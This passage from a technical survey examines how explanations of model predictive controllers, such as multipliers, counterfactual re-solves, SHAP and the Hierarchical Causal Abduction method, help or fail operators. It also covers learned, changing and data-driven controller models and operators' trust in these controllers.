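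In a nonconvex problem, a multiplier describes the problem only near the solution the solver found. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) includes an exercise with the cost $x^4 - 2x^2$, which is lowest at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. If we add the limit $x \le 0.5$, a solver that starts at 0.4 and always moves downhill stops at the limit, with a cost of −0.44 and a multiplier of 1.5. If it starts at −0.4, it reaches $x = -1$, where the cost is −1 and the limit's multiplier is zero. Someone who saw only the first result would blame the limit for the high cost, although a different starting point would have given a lower cost under the same limit.

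Even in linear problems, a small change can have a larger effect than one would calculate from the multipliers. Siang and O'Connor note that a minor shift in one operating limit can change which constraints are active, after which the old multipliers no longer apply.

### Asking why the controller did not do something else

Operators usually have an alternative in mind when they question an action. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes planning tools that add the user's question as a constraint to a hypothetical copy of the problem, and let the user add more if the answer is unsatisfactory.

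The dryer's operator might ask why the first section gets 2.4 units of steam and not 2. Fixing $u_1 = 2$ and solving again gives the same result as the separate loops and raises the cost by 0.2, from 0.8 to 1. If the press matters more than usual that day, for a reason missing from the cost function, the operator may reasonably choose 2 units anyway.

Re-solving the problem can also give several correct answers to the same question. The first section returns to 2 units if the steam limit rises to 2, if the designer removes the reel error from the cost, or if the uncorrected error at the reel falls from 3 points to 2. Each of these explains the extra steam, and which explanation helps depends on what the operator already knows and can change.

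Commercial software already uses this approach. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* describes AVA, an adviser that the software company AspenTech offers with its industrial controllers. In a demonstration, a user asks about a crude oil unit running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. AVA takes a snapshot of the controller, simulates changing each variable in turn, and ranks the results by how close they come to the target. Changing variables one at a time could miss two limits that restrict the same thing. Dow tested AVA on a couple of controllers, and its specialists felt it added little to what their existing displays showed.

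### The smallest change that would alter the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR* (Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck, 2021) starts from an alternative decision and looks for the smallest change in the data that would have made it optimal. For example, a patient with an appointment in three months might learn that it would have been next month if their urgency had been rated 5 instead of 3.

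For problems that select items to maximise their total value, they prove that a single re-solve is enough. If item $j$ was rejected, the value at which it would have been selected is

$$\bar{c}_j = c_j + \left( \max_{x} \, c^\top x \; - \max_{x:\, x_j = 1} c^\top x \right).$$

The bracketed term is the loss from forcing item $j$ into the solution, so raising the item's value by that amount makes up for it.

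The same calculation works with costs for the two boilers described earlier. They must supply 10 units of steam, at 1.00 per unit from the first boiler and 1.01 from the second. Moving the whole load to the second boiler raises the bill from 10 to 10.1, so the second boiler's price would have to fall by 0.01 per unit to match the first. An operator can see from this how close the two options were in cost.

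At a price of exactly 1.00 the boilers tie, and the solver might still choose the first. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, define three kinds of counterfactual that treat such cases differently:

- A weak counterfactual makes the desired decision one of the best. A price of 1.00 does this.
- A strong counterfactual gives every best solution the desired property. Any price below 1.00 does this, so there is no smallest sufficient reduction.
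- A relative counterfactual makes the desired decision possible at a cost within a chosen factor of the original optimum. With a factor of 1.01, the price need not change at all, because the second boiler costs only 1% more.

Kurtz and colleagues found that relative counterfactuals take about as long to compute as the original solution, while weak and strong ones appear intractable in general. They also recommend ordinary what-if re-solves, because these are usually much easier.

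Korikov and colleagues exclude ties because it is unsatisfying to hear that the alternative was just as good and lost through an arbitrary detail of the algorithm. For a controller, that may be the most useful explanation, because an operator who knows that two plans tied can stop looking for a reason why one was chosen over the other.

Problems with on/off decisions, such as which pumps to run, are much harder. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions, finding a counterfactual for these problems is harder than solving the original problem, even if only one constraint may change. Their methods took up to a few hours on problems with as many as 40 items, which is far too long for a controller that acts every minute. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer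 Optimization* (2026) uses decision trees that imitate the solver, which brings back the risk that the imitation is wrong.

All this work explains each decision separately, but a controller's earlier actions helped produce the state it now faces. Re-solving the problem from the current greenhouse temperature with a limit of 26°C shows what the controller would do if the limit changed now. If the limit had been 26°C all day, the greenhouse might already be warmer.

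### Attribution methods and the forecast

Researchers often use LIME and SHAP to divide credit for an action among the controller's current measurements, but this can miss the reason for the action. Suppose a greenhouse has identical readings on two mornings, including a temperature of 22°C, but the forecast is for sunshine on one and cloud on the other. The controller cools fully on the first morning and not at all on the second. A surrogate that receives only the current readings must predict the same action and produce the same attributions for both mornings, so its attributions cannot explain why the controller acted differently.

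Supplying the forecast as an input solves part of the problem. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a learned controller for compressed air receives a forecast, and SHAP can attribute part of an action to it. In the greenhouse, this would show the operator that the forecast increased the cooling, but not that the controller was acting to keep the temperature within a limit three steps ahead.

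SHAP can also give different but correct explanations depending on whether the analyst counts a limit as an input. Suppose the dryer's 2.4 units of steam are explained by comparison with a sheet that is on target everywhere and needs no extra steam. SHAP attributes 1.8 units to wetness at the press and 0.6 to wetness at the reel. It attributes none to the steam limit, which is the same in both cases. If the analyst instead treats the limit as an input that is normally 3, SHAP attributes about 1.87 units to the press, 0.27 to the reel and 0.27 to the limit.

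Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, trained a neural network to imitate an MPC controller and applied SHAP to the network. The controller adjusts a reactor's coolant temperature to keep the outlet concentration steady. When the researchers changed the feed concentration in a simulation, SHAP attributed most of the coolant's response to it. The outlet concentration received a smaller share, which disappeared once the reactor settled, and the unchanged feed temperature received none. This is a sensible explanation of a response to a measured disturbance, though an operator could have read much of it from the trends.

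Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan argue that such an imitation may lose critical information, and propose applying attribution directly to the MPC controller. The real controller would solve its problem again for each comparison, with some measurements replaced by typical values. This makes attribution a systematic form of re-solving and avoids the surrogate's errors. An analyst could also include the forecast and the limits among the inputs. Direct attribution therefore considerably weakens the case against attribution methods. It takes more computation, since 20 inputs have more than a million combinations, although SHAP can sample them. Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan announced tests on a reactor and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, but their abstract contains no results.

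### Hierarchical Causal Abduction

Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif's method, Hierarchical Causal Abduction (HCA), needs access to the optimisation problem and produces an explanation in six steps.

1. **Physical graph.** Engineers draw a graph of how the plant's variables affect one another, with a sign on each link. Sunshine raises the greenhouse temperature, for example, and ventilation lowers it. HCA follows the links forward from a forecast to the limits it threatens, or backward from a limit to possible causes.
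2. **Multipliers.** HCA treats a hard limit as active if its multiplier exceeds a threshold, which engineers calibrate for each kind of variable.
3. **Lagged causal discovery.** An algorithm called PCMCI searches about three months of records for earlier changes that help to predict the controller's actions. It might find that heating tends to follow a drop in outdoor temperature two hours before.
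4. **Ranked hypotheses.** HCA considers five possible reasons in a fixed order: a limit is active, the alternatives are infeasible, the action prevents a predicted violation, it saves money, or it matches past patterns. The first one with enough support becomes the main explanation.
5. **Re-solve.** HCA removes the suspected limit and solves the problem again, to see whether the action changes and whether the new plan breaks the limit.
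6. **Text.** A language model, GPT-4o, turns the collected evidence into a paragraph.

The re-solve is the strongest part of this design because it tests the suspected reason on the controller itself. The useful check is whether the current action changes. Checking whether the new plan breaks the limit adds little. If removing the limit lets the controller find a plan with a better objective value, that plan must break the limit, or the controller could have chosen it before.

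Because HCA tests hypotheses in a fixed order, it can miss a reason. Suppose the building heating described earlier starts at four because electricity is cheap then, although starting at six would still warm the rooms by seven. Without the temperature limit, the controller would not heat at all, so HCA gives the limit as the reason without testing the price. Re-solving with a constant price would move the start to six and show that the price determined the timing.

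The greenhouse needs a different procedure because its comfort limits are soft and have no multipliers. HCA ranks these limits by how steeply each penalty rises at the current state, then removes them one at a time and re-solves. But when the controller acts early, the temperature is still comfortable and the penalty is nearly flat, so the ranking is little help in explaining actions that depend on a forecast.

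One of the paper's examples also shows that an explanation can include a correct forecast but misstate its consequences. The controller turns on the heating at 05:30 on a cold morning. LIME's explanation is the low temperatures inside and outside. HCA's explanation is that without heating, the greenhouse would cool to 17.5°C by 10:30 and violate the "minimum safety constraint" of 18°C. This is more informative, but the paper sets the controller's hard limits at 14°C and 30°C, and 18°C is only the lower end of the comfort range. An operator who believed HCA's explanation would think that delaying the heating was unsafe.

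### How well the explanations scored

Naagarajan and colleagues tested HCA on 176 situations from a simulated greenhouse with real weather, a building's energy system and the Tennessee Eastman process. Their main measure, answer correctness, scores each explanation from 0 to 1 by comparing its text with a reference written by people. The table also gives scores for HCA with one source of evidence removed and for some alternatives.

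| | Greenhouse | Building | Tennessee Eastman |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCA | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Without the physical graph | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.393 |
| Without causal discovery | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
| Without multipliers | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.391 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| SHAP | 0.304 | 0.206 | 0.308 |
| Inverse optimal control | 0.354 | 0.316 | 0.335 |
| Sensitivity analysis with decision trees | 0.357 | 0.194 | 0.378 |

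HCA scored highest of the methods compared in all three settings. Its score was 34% higher than the next best method's in the greenhouse, 22% higher in the building, where a neural network came second with 0.324, and 7% higher on the Tennessee Eastman process. The headline improvement over LIME is for the greenhouse, where LIME was not the strongest competitor.

The paper's abstract says that every source of evidence is essential. The greenhouse and building results support this, but the Tennessee Eastman results do not. There, removing the graph or the multipliers lowered the score by only 3% to 4%, and removing causal discovery raised it slightly, from 0.406 to 0.415. The paper acknowledges this rise but still concludes that all the components add something. The result shows that HCA can do without causal discovery in at least one plant, though the difference is too small to show that causal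 discovery does harm.

Naagarajan and colleagues raised the scores much more by calibrating the multiplier thresholds for each plant. On data they had not used for calibration, the scores were 0.894 for the building and 0.880 for the Tennessee Eastman process. The paper's figure of about 0.88 comes from these two scores and does not apply to the greenhouse, whose soft limits have no multipliers to calibrate. The tests that removed one component used the uncalibrated settings, so the graph and causal discovery may matter less once HCA's thresholds are calibrated.

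Seven experts (four control engineers, two psychologists and a mathematician) also gave 155 ratings of HCA's explanations. On a 5-point scale, the averages were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. The experts often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.26 for clarity and 0.12 for accuracy. They were more consistent when comparing methods, and preferred HCA to LIME in 62% to 68% of cases, depending on the question.

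HCA was designed to explain actions taken because of a forecast, but it still often described them as reactions to current conditions. The rate of this error reached 45% in the greenhouse, 30% on the Tennessee Eastman process and 15% in the building. Naagarajan and colleagues attribute it to causal discovery, which gives more weight to recent changes than to forecasts and has too few examples of rare events such as cold snaps.

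### Does a similar text mean a faithful explanation?

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reason that determined the action. Answer correctness instead measures how well the text matches what the annotators wrote, so a faithful explanation would lose points if the annotators misunderstood the controller. Two texts can also agree on the time, the temperature and the weather but differ on the reason for the action, such as whether the heating started because of a limit or a price.

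Naagarajan and colleagues support the measure by reporting that it correlates strongly with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that two texts share in the same order. This is weak support because both measures compare texts and neither involves the controller.

The paper's separate "faithfulness" score measures only the share of statements that the current readings or multipliers support. HCA scored 0.312 in the greenhouse, 0.092 on the Tennessee Eastman process and zero in the building, while simple templates that repeat the readings scored close to 1. Naagarajan and colleagues reply that a correct explanation may refer to a forecast, which the current readings do not contain. This objection is fair, but it leaves the paper without a measure of whether the explanations describe the controller accurately.

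The language model adds a further risk, because it can make up an explanation. In *Large Language Model-Based Interpretable Machine Learning Control in Building Energy Systems* (2024), a language model had to explain a SHAP result in which more sunshine reduced the energy used for cooling. It suggested that solar power might be offsetting the demand, which was plausible but not supported by the SHAP values. Heiko Claussen of AspenTech told Chemical Processing that a language model asked to explain a controller on its own would make up an answer. *How we made greenhouse controllers explain themselves*, about an earlier system from Naagarajan's group, gives the same reason for tying each answer to the solver's active constraints, multipliers and costs, which a grower can then check.

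HCA limits this risk by using the language model only to write up evidence. In a test on 67 greenhouse situations, however, the first cause named was correct 71% of the time with a fixed template and 90% with GPT-4o. Another measure of how well the causes were ranked hardly changed. The model may therefore affect which cause a reader sees first, even when the evidence is the same.

Re-solving the controller's problem would test faithfulness more directly. For each explanation, an evaluator could remove the stated reason, such as a limit, a forecast or a price, and record how often the action changes. The evaluator would also need to remove reasons the explanation left out, to catch cases like the heating that starts at four, and to remove some reasons together, because several limits can restrict the same thing. HCA's re-solves take about a tenth of a second each in the greenhouse, so an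 evaluator could run thousands of these tests in a few minutes.

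## What happens when the controller's model is learned and keeps changing?

If software regularly refits a controller's model to new plant data, the same state can produce a different action a month later. Durand and Messina included this as the last case in their 2020 programme, which aimed to explain changes in the actions of an economic model predictive controller (EMPC) by changes in its neural-network model and the process data.

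Suppose the second section of the paper dryer becomes fouled, so that a unit of steam there removes only half a point of moisture at the reel instead of 1. For the same sheet as before, with the second section at its limit, the controller now minimises

$$(2-u_1)^2 + (3 - 0.5\,u_1 - 0.5)^2,$$

and the steam in the first section rises from 2.4 to 2.6 units. This is correct if the section really is fouled. But if a faulty reel sensor distorted last month's data, the section may be as effective as ever and the extra 0.2 units are a mistake. The sheet, the limits and the costs are identical in both cases, so the operator has to judge the evidence behind the update.

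### Why a network's weights are poor evidence

In the 2022 talk described earlier, the Wayne State group compared a reactor network's weights before and after retraining it for a changed reactor. They hoped to find an interpretable property that would show whether a model reflected the physics. The abstract of *Data-Gathering Lyapunov-Based Economic Model Predictive Control* contains no weights or other numbers, only the call for a more rigorous definition.

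One reason to expect little from such a comparison is that different weights can produce exactly the same model. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = 2\tanh(x) - \tanh(3x).$$

Swapping the two units changes all four weights but none of the predictions. Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. With 10 such units, these two operations alone give $10! \times 2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent sets of weights.

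Retraining from the old weights makes a complete reshuffle of the units' roles less likely, but the size of a weight change still doesn't measure its effect. If a unit's output stays close to 1 throughout normal operation, its incoming weight could double with almost no effect, while a change to its outgoing weight would shift every prediction.

Durand and Messina had planned to examine which units activate for certain inputs, and how sensitive the network's outputs are to particular weights. Both techniques could help describe one network, but comparing two networks this way requires some assurance that a given unit plays the same role in each.

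### Comparing what the old and new models do

Engineers can avoid this problem by comparing behaviour. They can apply the same change in an input to both models and plot the predicted responses. They can also solve the control problem with each model at the same state $x$ and record the difference in the actions:

$$\Delta u(x) = \pi_{\text{new}}(x) - \pi_{\text{old}}(x).$$

Both calculations must use the same forecast, limits and costs. They must also start the solver from the same plan, since a nonlinear problem may have several local optima. In the dryer, the comparison shows 0.2 extra units of steam in the first section and a halved response at the reel. An engineer can then inspect the second section or test it with a small change in steam.

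The change in the first section appears only in states where the second section's steam limit restricts the controller. For a sheet 1 point too wet at both places, the first section receives 1 unit under either model, because the second section can still correct the reel by itself.

Response plots can also show when a model has learned the controller's behaviour instead of the plant's, and so predicts that heating cools a building. An operator could spot the wrong sign without knowing anything about neural networks.

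A difference between the models does not show which one is better. *When Experience Helps or Hinders* (2026) measures the difference and its usefulness separately for learning robots. The measures of difference are changes in parameters, changes in action rules and how often the old and new policies disagree on a common set of observations. To find out whether a change is useful, the paper takes two identical copies of a controller, gives one the old policy and the other the new one, and compares their costs on the same tasks. It then lets both copies learn for another 1,000 interactions and tests them again, since a policy that is better at first may not stay better.

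A process plant has no identical copy on which to compare the old and new controllers. Engineers can instead check which model better predicts recent data that neither was fitted to, and try both controllers in simulation. If the new model predicts worse, they have good reason to reject the update. If it predicts better, the controller may still not choose better actions.

### Models written as short equations

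Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy, tries to make the model itself readable. The analyst supplies a library of candidate terms, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $xu$, and an algorithm looks for a few that reproduce the measured rates of change. With the measured rates in $\dot X$, the values of the candidate terms in $\Theta(X,U)$ and their coefficients in $W$, the problem is

$$\min_W \; \|\dot X - \Theta(X,U)\,W\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W\|_0.$$

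The last term counts the nonzero coefficients, so a larger $\lambda$ favours a shorter equation. In practice, the algorithm usually fits all the coefficients, sets the small ones to zero and refits the rest, repeating this until the equation stops changing. Durand notes that calling such models interpretable assumes that simpler models are more physically realistic.

*Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Rapid Model Recovery* (Quade, Abel and colleagues, 2018) applies the same preference for simplicity to model updates. The method first checks whether predictions and measurements diverge faster than the model's own dynamics would explain. It then looks for the fewest changes that restore the fit, which may include adjusting coefficients, deleting terms or adding terms. In simulated periodic and chaotic systems, this approach needed less data and was less sensitive to noise than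 identifying a model from scratch.

Abdullah and Christofides (2023), in *Error-Triggered on-Line Model Updates for Sparse Identification-Based Feedback Control*, brought such updates to MPC. When the prediction error over a recent period exceeds a threshold, their method recalculates the coefficients from the latest data and allows only limited changes to the equation's structure. They applied it to two reactors, one of them under EMPC with time-varying operation. They meant the method to handle changes such as catalyst deactivation. An operator could understand a report that the reaction term had fallen by a fifth, and compare it with the age of the catalyst.

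Ordinary SINDy needs estimates of how fast the measurements change, which noise easily ruins. If each reading may be wrong by 0.1 and readings are 0.01 seconds apart, the estimated rate can be wrong by 20 units per second. López, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *WSINDy for Model Predictive Control with Applications to Fusion, Drones, and Chaos*, avoid this with a smooth function $\phi$ that is zero at both ends of a time window. Integration by parts gives

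$$-\int \dot\phi(t)\,x(t)\,dt = \int \phi(t)\,\Theta(x(t),u(t))\,W\,dt,$$

so the method differentiates the known function $\phi$ instead of the noisy data. In simulations including a drone and the edge of a fusion plasma, this gave longer useful predictions and lower control costs under noise than ordinary SINDy, a neural network and other baselines.

A short equation can still be physically misleading. Suppose a reaction rate follows $e^{Ex}$ but the library contains only powers of $x$. Near $x=0$, a good fit is

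$$1 + E\,x + \tfrac{1}{2}E^2x^2.$$

If $E$ rises from 1 to 1.2, the second coefficient rises by 20% and the third by 44%, so one physical change looks like two unrelated ones. Quade and colleagues warn that a poor library can prevent the method from finding the correct model.

Updating the model from a short stretch of data can also select the wrong equation. If $x$ has stayed close to 1, the terms $x^2$ and $2x-1$ fit almost equally well, but at $x=2$ they give 4 and 3. An economic controller may move the plant to a state where the two terms differ because the chosen equation makes that state look profitable. Even a correct, readable model does not make the controller's actions obvious, as the paper dryer example shows.

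### Controllers without an explicit model

Data-driven predictive control predicts directly from recorded data instead of fitting a model. The controller stores recorded sequences of inputs and outputs as the columns of a matrix $D$, and builds each prediction as a weighted sum of these columns, $Da$, where $a$ is the vector of weights. The first part of $Da$ must match the plant's most recent measurements, and the rest is the predicted future. For a linear plant with noise-free and sufficiently varied recordings, this method gives the same predictions as an exact model.

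If the recordings are noisy and there are enough of them, weighted sums of them can produce any future, including one in which the plant reaches its target without the necessary inputs. Designers therefore add a penalty to the cost, such as $\lambda\|a\|^2$, where $a$ is the vector of weights. The penalty limits the predictions, but it is hard to tell from it what relation between inputs and outputs the controller is using.

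Klädtke and Schulze Darup (2025), in *Towards explainable data-driven predictive control with regularizations*, recover that relation as an "implicit predictor". This is a formula for the outputs that one could add to the problem as a constraint without changing its optimal solutions. For a controller that tracks a reference with a quadratic cost and has no output limits, they obtain

$$\hat y = (\lambda Q_{\text{reg}} + Q)^{-1}\left(\lambda Q_{\text{reg}}\,\hat y_{\text{LS}} + Q\,y_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

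Here $\hat y_{\text{LS}}$ is the ordinary least-squares prediction from the recordings, $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference and $Q$ contains the weights on tracking errors. The matrix $Q_{\text{reg}}$ is larger in directions where the least-squares prediction fits the recordings more closely.

The controller's predictions are thus a compromise between fitting the data and meeting the objective. Suppose the target is 22°C, the least-squares prediction for some plan is 28°C, and $Q$, $Q_{\text{reg}}$ and $\lambda$ are all 1. The controller then predicts 25°C. If the operator raises the target to 24°C, the prediction for the same plan rises to 26°C, although the plant has not changed. An operator who used a display of predicted values to check the controller would therefore see values that depend partly on the target.

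New data can change the predictions even if the plant stays the same. If the number of recordings doubles and their typical errors stay the same, $Q_{\text{reg}}$ halves. The prediction in the example then falls from 25 to 24°C, further from what the data suggest. Klädtke and Schulze Darup recommend preventing this by increasing $\lambda$ in proportion to the number of recordings.

They also show that the penalty $\lambda\|a\|^2$ pulls the inputs towards those that past inputs would predict for the current state. A large $\lambda$ therefore keeps predictions closer to the data but also makes the controller act more as it did in the past. They suggest separate weights, a very large one on departures from the least-squares prediction and a small or zero one on departures from past inputs.

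The implicit predictor shows which assumptions about the plant are built into the controller, but those assumptions may be wrong. The formula above also doesn't cover general economic objectives. *Soft projections for robust data-driven control* (2026) notes that incorporating new data while the controller runs is not straightforward when the model is only implicit. It proposes controllers in which the mathematical operation behind the penalty appears explicitly.

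### How much time is there to replace a model?

A plant may change so quickly that nobody can assess the new model before the controller needs it. Durand's 2020 theorems address this case for Lyapunov-based economic model predictive control (EMPC). If the change is small enough, the controller can keep using the old model and the plant stays in its stability region. After a larger change, the plant may leave that region, which reveals the change if nothing has done so earlier. A simple backup controller then takes over while software gathers data and identifies a new model.

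Durand derives a lower limit on the number of sampling periods available before the plant can leave a larger safe region. In simplified form, if the Lyapunov function $V$ has reached $V_d$ at detection and can rise by at most $r$ per period, the number is

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{\rho_{\text{safe}} - V_d}{r} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\rho_{\text{safe}}$ marks the edge of the safe region and the brackets mean rounding down. With $\rho_{\text{safe}} = 1800$, $V_d = 1300$ and an invented $r$ of 120, there are four periods, or 144 seconds at the 36-second interval in Durand's reactor simulations. If the new model is accurate enough and the old and new stability regions overlap suitably, a backup controller redesigned for the new model can bring the plant back, after which EMPC resumes.

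In one of Durand's simulations with extra heat, the reactor left the safe region within 36 seconds of the backup controller taking over, before another measurement arrived. When Durand made the stability region smaller, from $V \le 1300$ to $V \le 1200$, the reactor was still in the safe region at the next measurement, and a controller using a new model then brought it back. Durand assumed that this model was available immediately and described the changed reactor perfectly, so the simulation leaves out the difficulty of identifying such a model from a few measurements.

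The theorems are also hard to use for live monitoring. Durand acknowledges that many of their conditions depend on properties of the current and future models that engineers probably could not determine, or would learn only after the change. For example, the maximum rise $r$ depends on how badly the old model will describe the plant after it changes. The theorems are more useful for design, where they show that a smaller operating region leaves more time to react.

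How fast the plant changes determines whether people have time to understand a new model before the controller starts using it. When a catalyst ages over weeks, people can compare the old and new models before switching. If the model must be replaced within one or two sampling periods, the replacement has to be automatic, and people can review it only afterwards.

### Planning through a learned world model

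In robotics and games, researchers also let a network learn the state variables. A latent world model converts observations, often images, into a list of numbers called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. A planner can then search for good actions as MPC does, but the numbers have no labels such as "temperature" or "speed".

Some of the missing labels can be recovered. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used simple linear formulas to recover object positions and scores from the internal states of two world models trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. Shifting those states along the directions the formulas identified changed the models' predictions correspondingly, which suggests that the models use this information.

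Reading the present state correctly does not guarantee that the model predicts the future correctly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) compared models' predictions several steps ahead with the latent states computed from what actually happened. They trained one model, TD-MPC2, to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. After 10 steps, the agreement was 97% when the model received the true positions and speeds, but only 30% when it received images, although the controller still solved the task.

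TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor predictions because it also learns to estimate long-term reward and to propose actions. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these parts and planned with the learned dynamics alone, performance with image inputs dropped sharply on the pole and on a pendulum. An explanation that showed only the predicted future would therefore omit much of what determined TD-MPC2's actions.

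*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tests whether the learned dynamics matter by keeping the planner and replacing the trained predictor with an untrained one. On a door-closing task, success fell from 28 of 30 attempts to none when the images contained simulated snow, but only from 28 to 27 when they were clear. With clear images, the planner barely needed the world model because it could close the door by greedily matching the current scene to its visual subgoals.

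Explaining why a planner rejected an alternative requires a correct prediction of what that alternative would have done. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested such predictions by applying the same actions in a simulator and in the model. In three LeWorldModel networks for a running robot, the current speed was readable, but the predicted effects of actions on speed five steps later were less accurate than predicting no effect. The overall change in the latent state was roughly right, but the part that represented speed moved in nearly the wrong direction and 1.7 to 2.6 times too far.

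None of five networks of another type showed this severe failure, though their predicted effects were still less accurate than readings from the real outcomes. The measurements were also imprecise. On the running robot, the readout explained only 13% to 20% of the variation in the effects, even from the real outcomes. *Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with TD-MPC2 on a pendulum. TD-MPC2's 10-step predictions beat a lookup of remembered examples in six of seven training settings. But when the researchers altered the model's internal state, the average error in the predicted response was larger than the true response in all seven. Their method assumed a linear relation between the latent state and the observations, so it may have missed dynamics stored in another form.

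These results weaken the case for using re-solving as an explanation when the model is learned. A re-solve still shows correctly which plan the controller would choose under different conditions, but its prediction of what would have happened may be wrong. Predictions about unfamiliar alternatives are especially doubtful. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that the model learned by MuZero, a game-playing planner, becomes less accurate as behaviour differs more from the behaviour that produced its training data.

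The labels can also become wrong when conditions change. *Before We Adapt* (2026) finds that TD-MPC's latent representation does not automatically stay the same when the physical setting changes. A formula that correctly read speed from the earlier representation may therefore need checking before anyone uses it to explain an updated model.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned model could help people find the cause of an agent's failure. They trained a second network on recordings in reverse order to generate an image of the situation in which the agent would have taken the desired action. Seventy people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game after the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object. Those who also saw the generated images identified the cause 65% of the time,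 compared with 27% for the others.

The researchers had deliberately trained the agent to depend on a fixed layout, so an image of the expected scene nearly revealed the answer. The agent, based on DreamerV3, also chose actions with a trained policy instead of planning at each step. Still, the images showed people a mismatch between the expected and actual surroundings, and an operator needs to find the same kind of mismatch when a controller's model no longer fits the plant.

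## Do operators understand these controllers, and do explanations help?

Most of what is known about how operators treat MPC comes from engineers who install and maintain the controllers, not from experiments. Forbes and colleagues report that operators who lose confidence in a controller can respond in two ways. Some switch it off whenever they don't understand its actions, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others hand it all responsibility and then blame it for every problem in the process. Both responses can occur even when the controller performs well. An explanation that persuades the first group to leave the controller on could make the second group rely on it more.

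### Limits that leave nothing to optimise

Operators can also disable a controller without switching it off, by tightening its limits. In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant with 39 years of experience, recalls visiting an oil refinery where an optimiser coordinated the controllers of a catalytic cracker and several distillation units. Staff had kept the optimiser off for a long time. Boder found that operators had gradually tightened the limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures, and on many of the outputs, until the optimiser had almost no freedom left. Boder calls this the most common problem with such controllers.

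Suppose a column's top temperature may range from 100 to 120°C and the most profitable value today is 117°C. An operator who is used to 108°C sets the limits to 107 and 109°C. The controller is still on, but it now does little more than hold a set point. Its moves are also very easy to predict, because they are confined to a 2-degree range. In effect, the operator has imposed the kind of restriction that a designer might add to make a controller easier to follow, but nobody has calculated how much profit this loses.

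One remedy is to show operators that cost. According to Elnawawi and colleagues, a 2011 patent by Peterson and co-inventors describes a method that calculates which limits to relax, and by how much, to bring the optimiser back to its proper targets. Another remedy is to lock most of the limits, so that operators can only turn the controller on or off and change a few essential values. Boder notes that an operator who dislikes the controller then has to switch it off openly, which forces engineers to deal with the problem. Few sites lock the limits this way, and doing so may discourage good operators from thinking about which limits matter.

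### Reasons for switching off that an explanation would not remove

Many of the other reasons Boder gives for switching off a controller are faults in the controller or its upkeep. The model may have been wrong from the start, or the plant may have changed since engineers fitted the model. The designers may have left out a limit that operators care about. The tuning, the cost function or the formula that estimates product quality from other measurements may be poor. An operator who turns off such a controller may be right, and an explanation would at best help engineers find the fault sooner. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* also stresses the need to maintain the sensors and lower-level loops as well as the MPC controller.

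Explanation has more to offer when the controller is right. The controller may relieve a limit by moving several inputs in a combination that operators dislike, and Boder says this can call for training. An operator may have missed the training while on leave, or may normally work outside and be covering for someone in the control room. Boder considers it quite reasonable for people who don't know how a controller works to switch it off, and recommends sessions at the control panel for every shift, ideally with a day of practice on a simulator.

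Operators also switch off controllers for two reasons that have little to do with understanding. When one part of a large controller works badly, they tend to switch off the whole controller because isolating the fault takes effort. Some operators also prefer to run the plant themselves.

Boder gives no counts for any of these, so it's impossible to say what share of controller switch-offs better explanations could prevent. Plant records alone would not settle this, because a log entry for a switch-off looks the same whether the operator was confused or had spotted a bad sensor.

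The service factor, the share of time a controller is on, is the usual measure of use and has the same weakness. A controller whose operators have tightened every limit can still have a service factor of 100%. In a 2012 lecture, the Norwegian oil company Statoil described normal MPC operation as having "at least 99% service factor", but this was an aim, not a measured average. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in Japan in which 33% of MPC users called responding to deteriorating performance a major problem. These figures are old, and neither measures understanding.

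### Relying on the controller too much

Operators who leave everything to MPC get less practice at running the plant. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* warns that they "easily and quickly lose the feeling" for how far to move the inputs when the controller is out of service. The practitioner also says that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations, so operators still need to know the process. They may therefore have to take over in the hardest conditions, when they are most out of practice. The practitioner thinks realistic training simulators are the best solution, but says that most users find them too expensive.

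This account is plausible, but it is based on experience and includes no measurements of how fast the skill fades. It suggests that explanations alone do little to prevent overreliance. An operator could follow every explanation during a quiet month and still not know how much steam to cut when the controller drops out. Only practice is likely to maintain the ability to act in the controller's place.

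### Displays for operators and engineers

For more than two decades, interface designers have tried to make MPC easier to follow. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) began the work in *The MPC elucidator* with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what operators need to know and decide as they work. They found that the usual displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not support operators well in monitoring the controller, diagnosing problems or adjusting it. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, which use a refinery's MPC as a design case, list among the problems of computerised displays the "keyhole effect", in which the user sees a large plant one piece at a time through a small screen.

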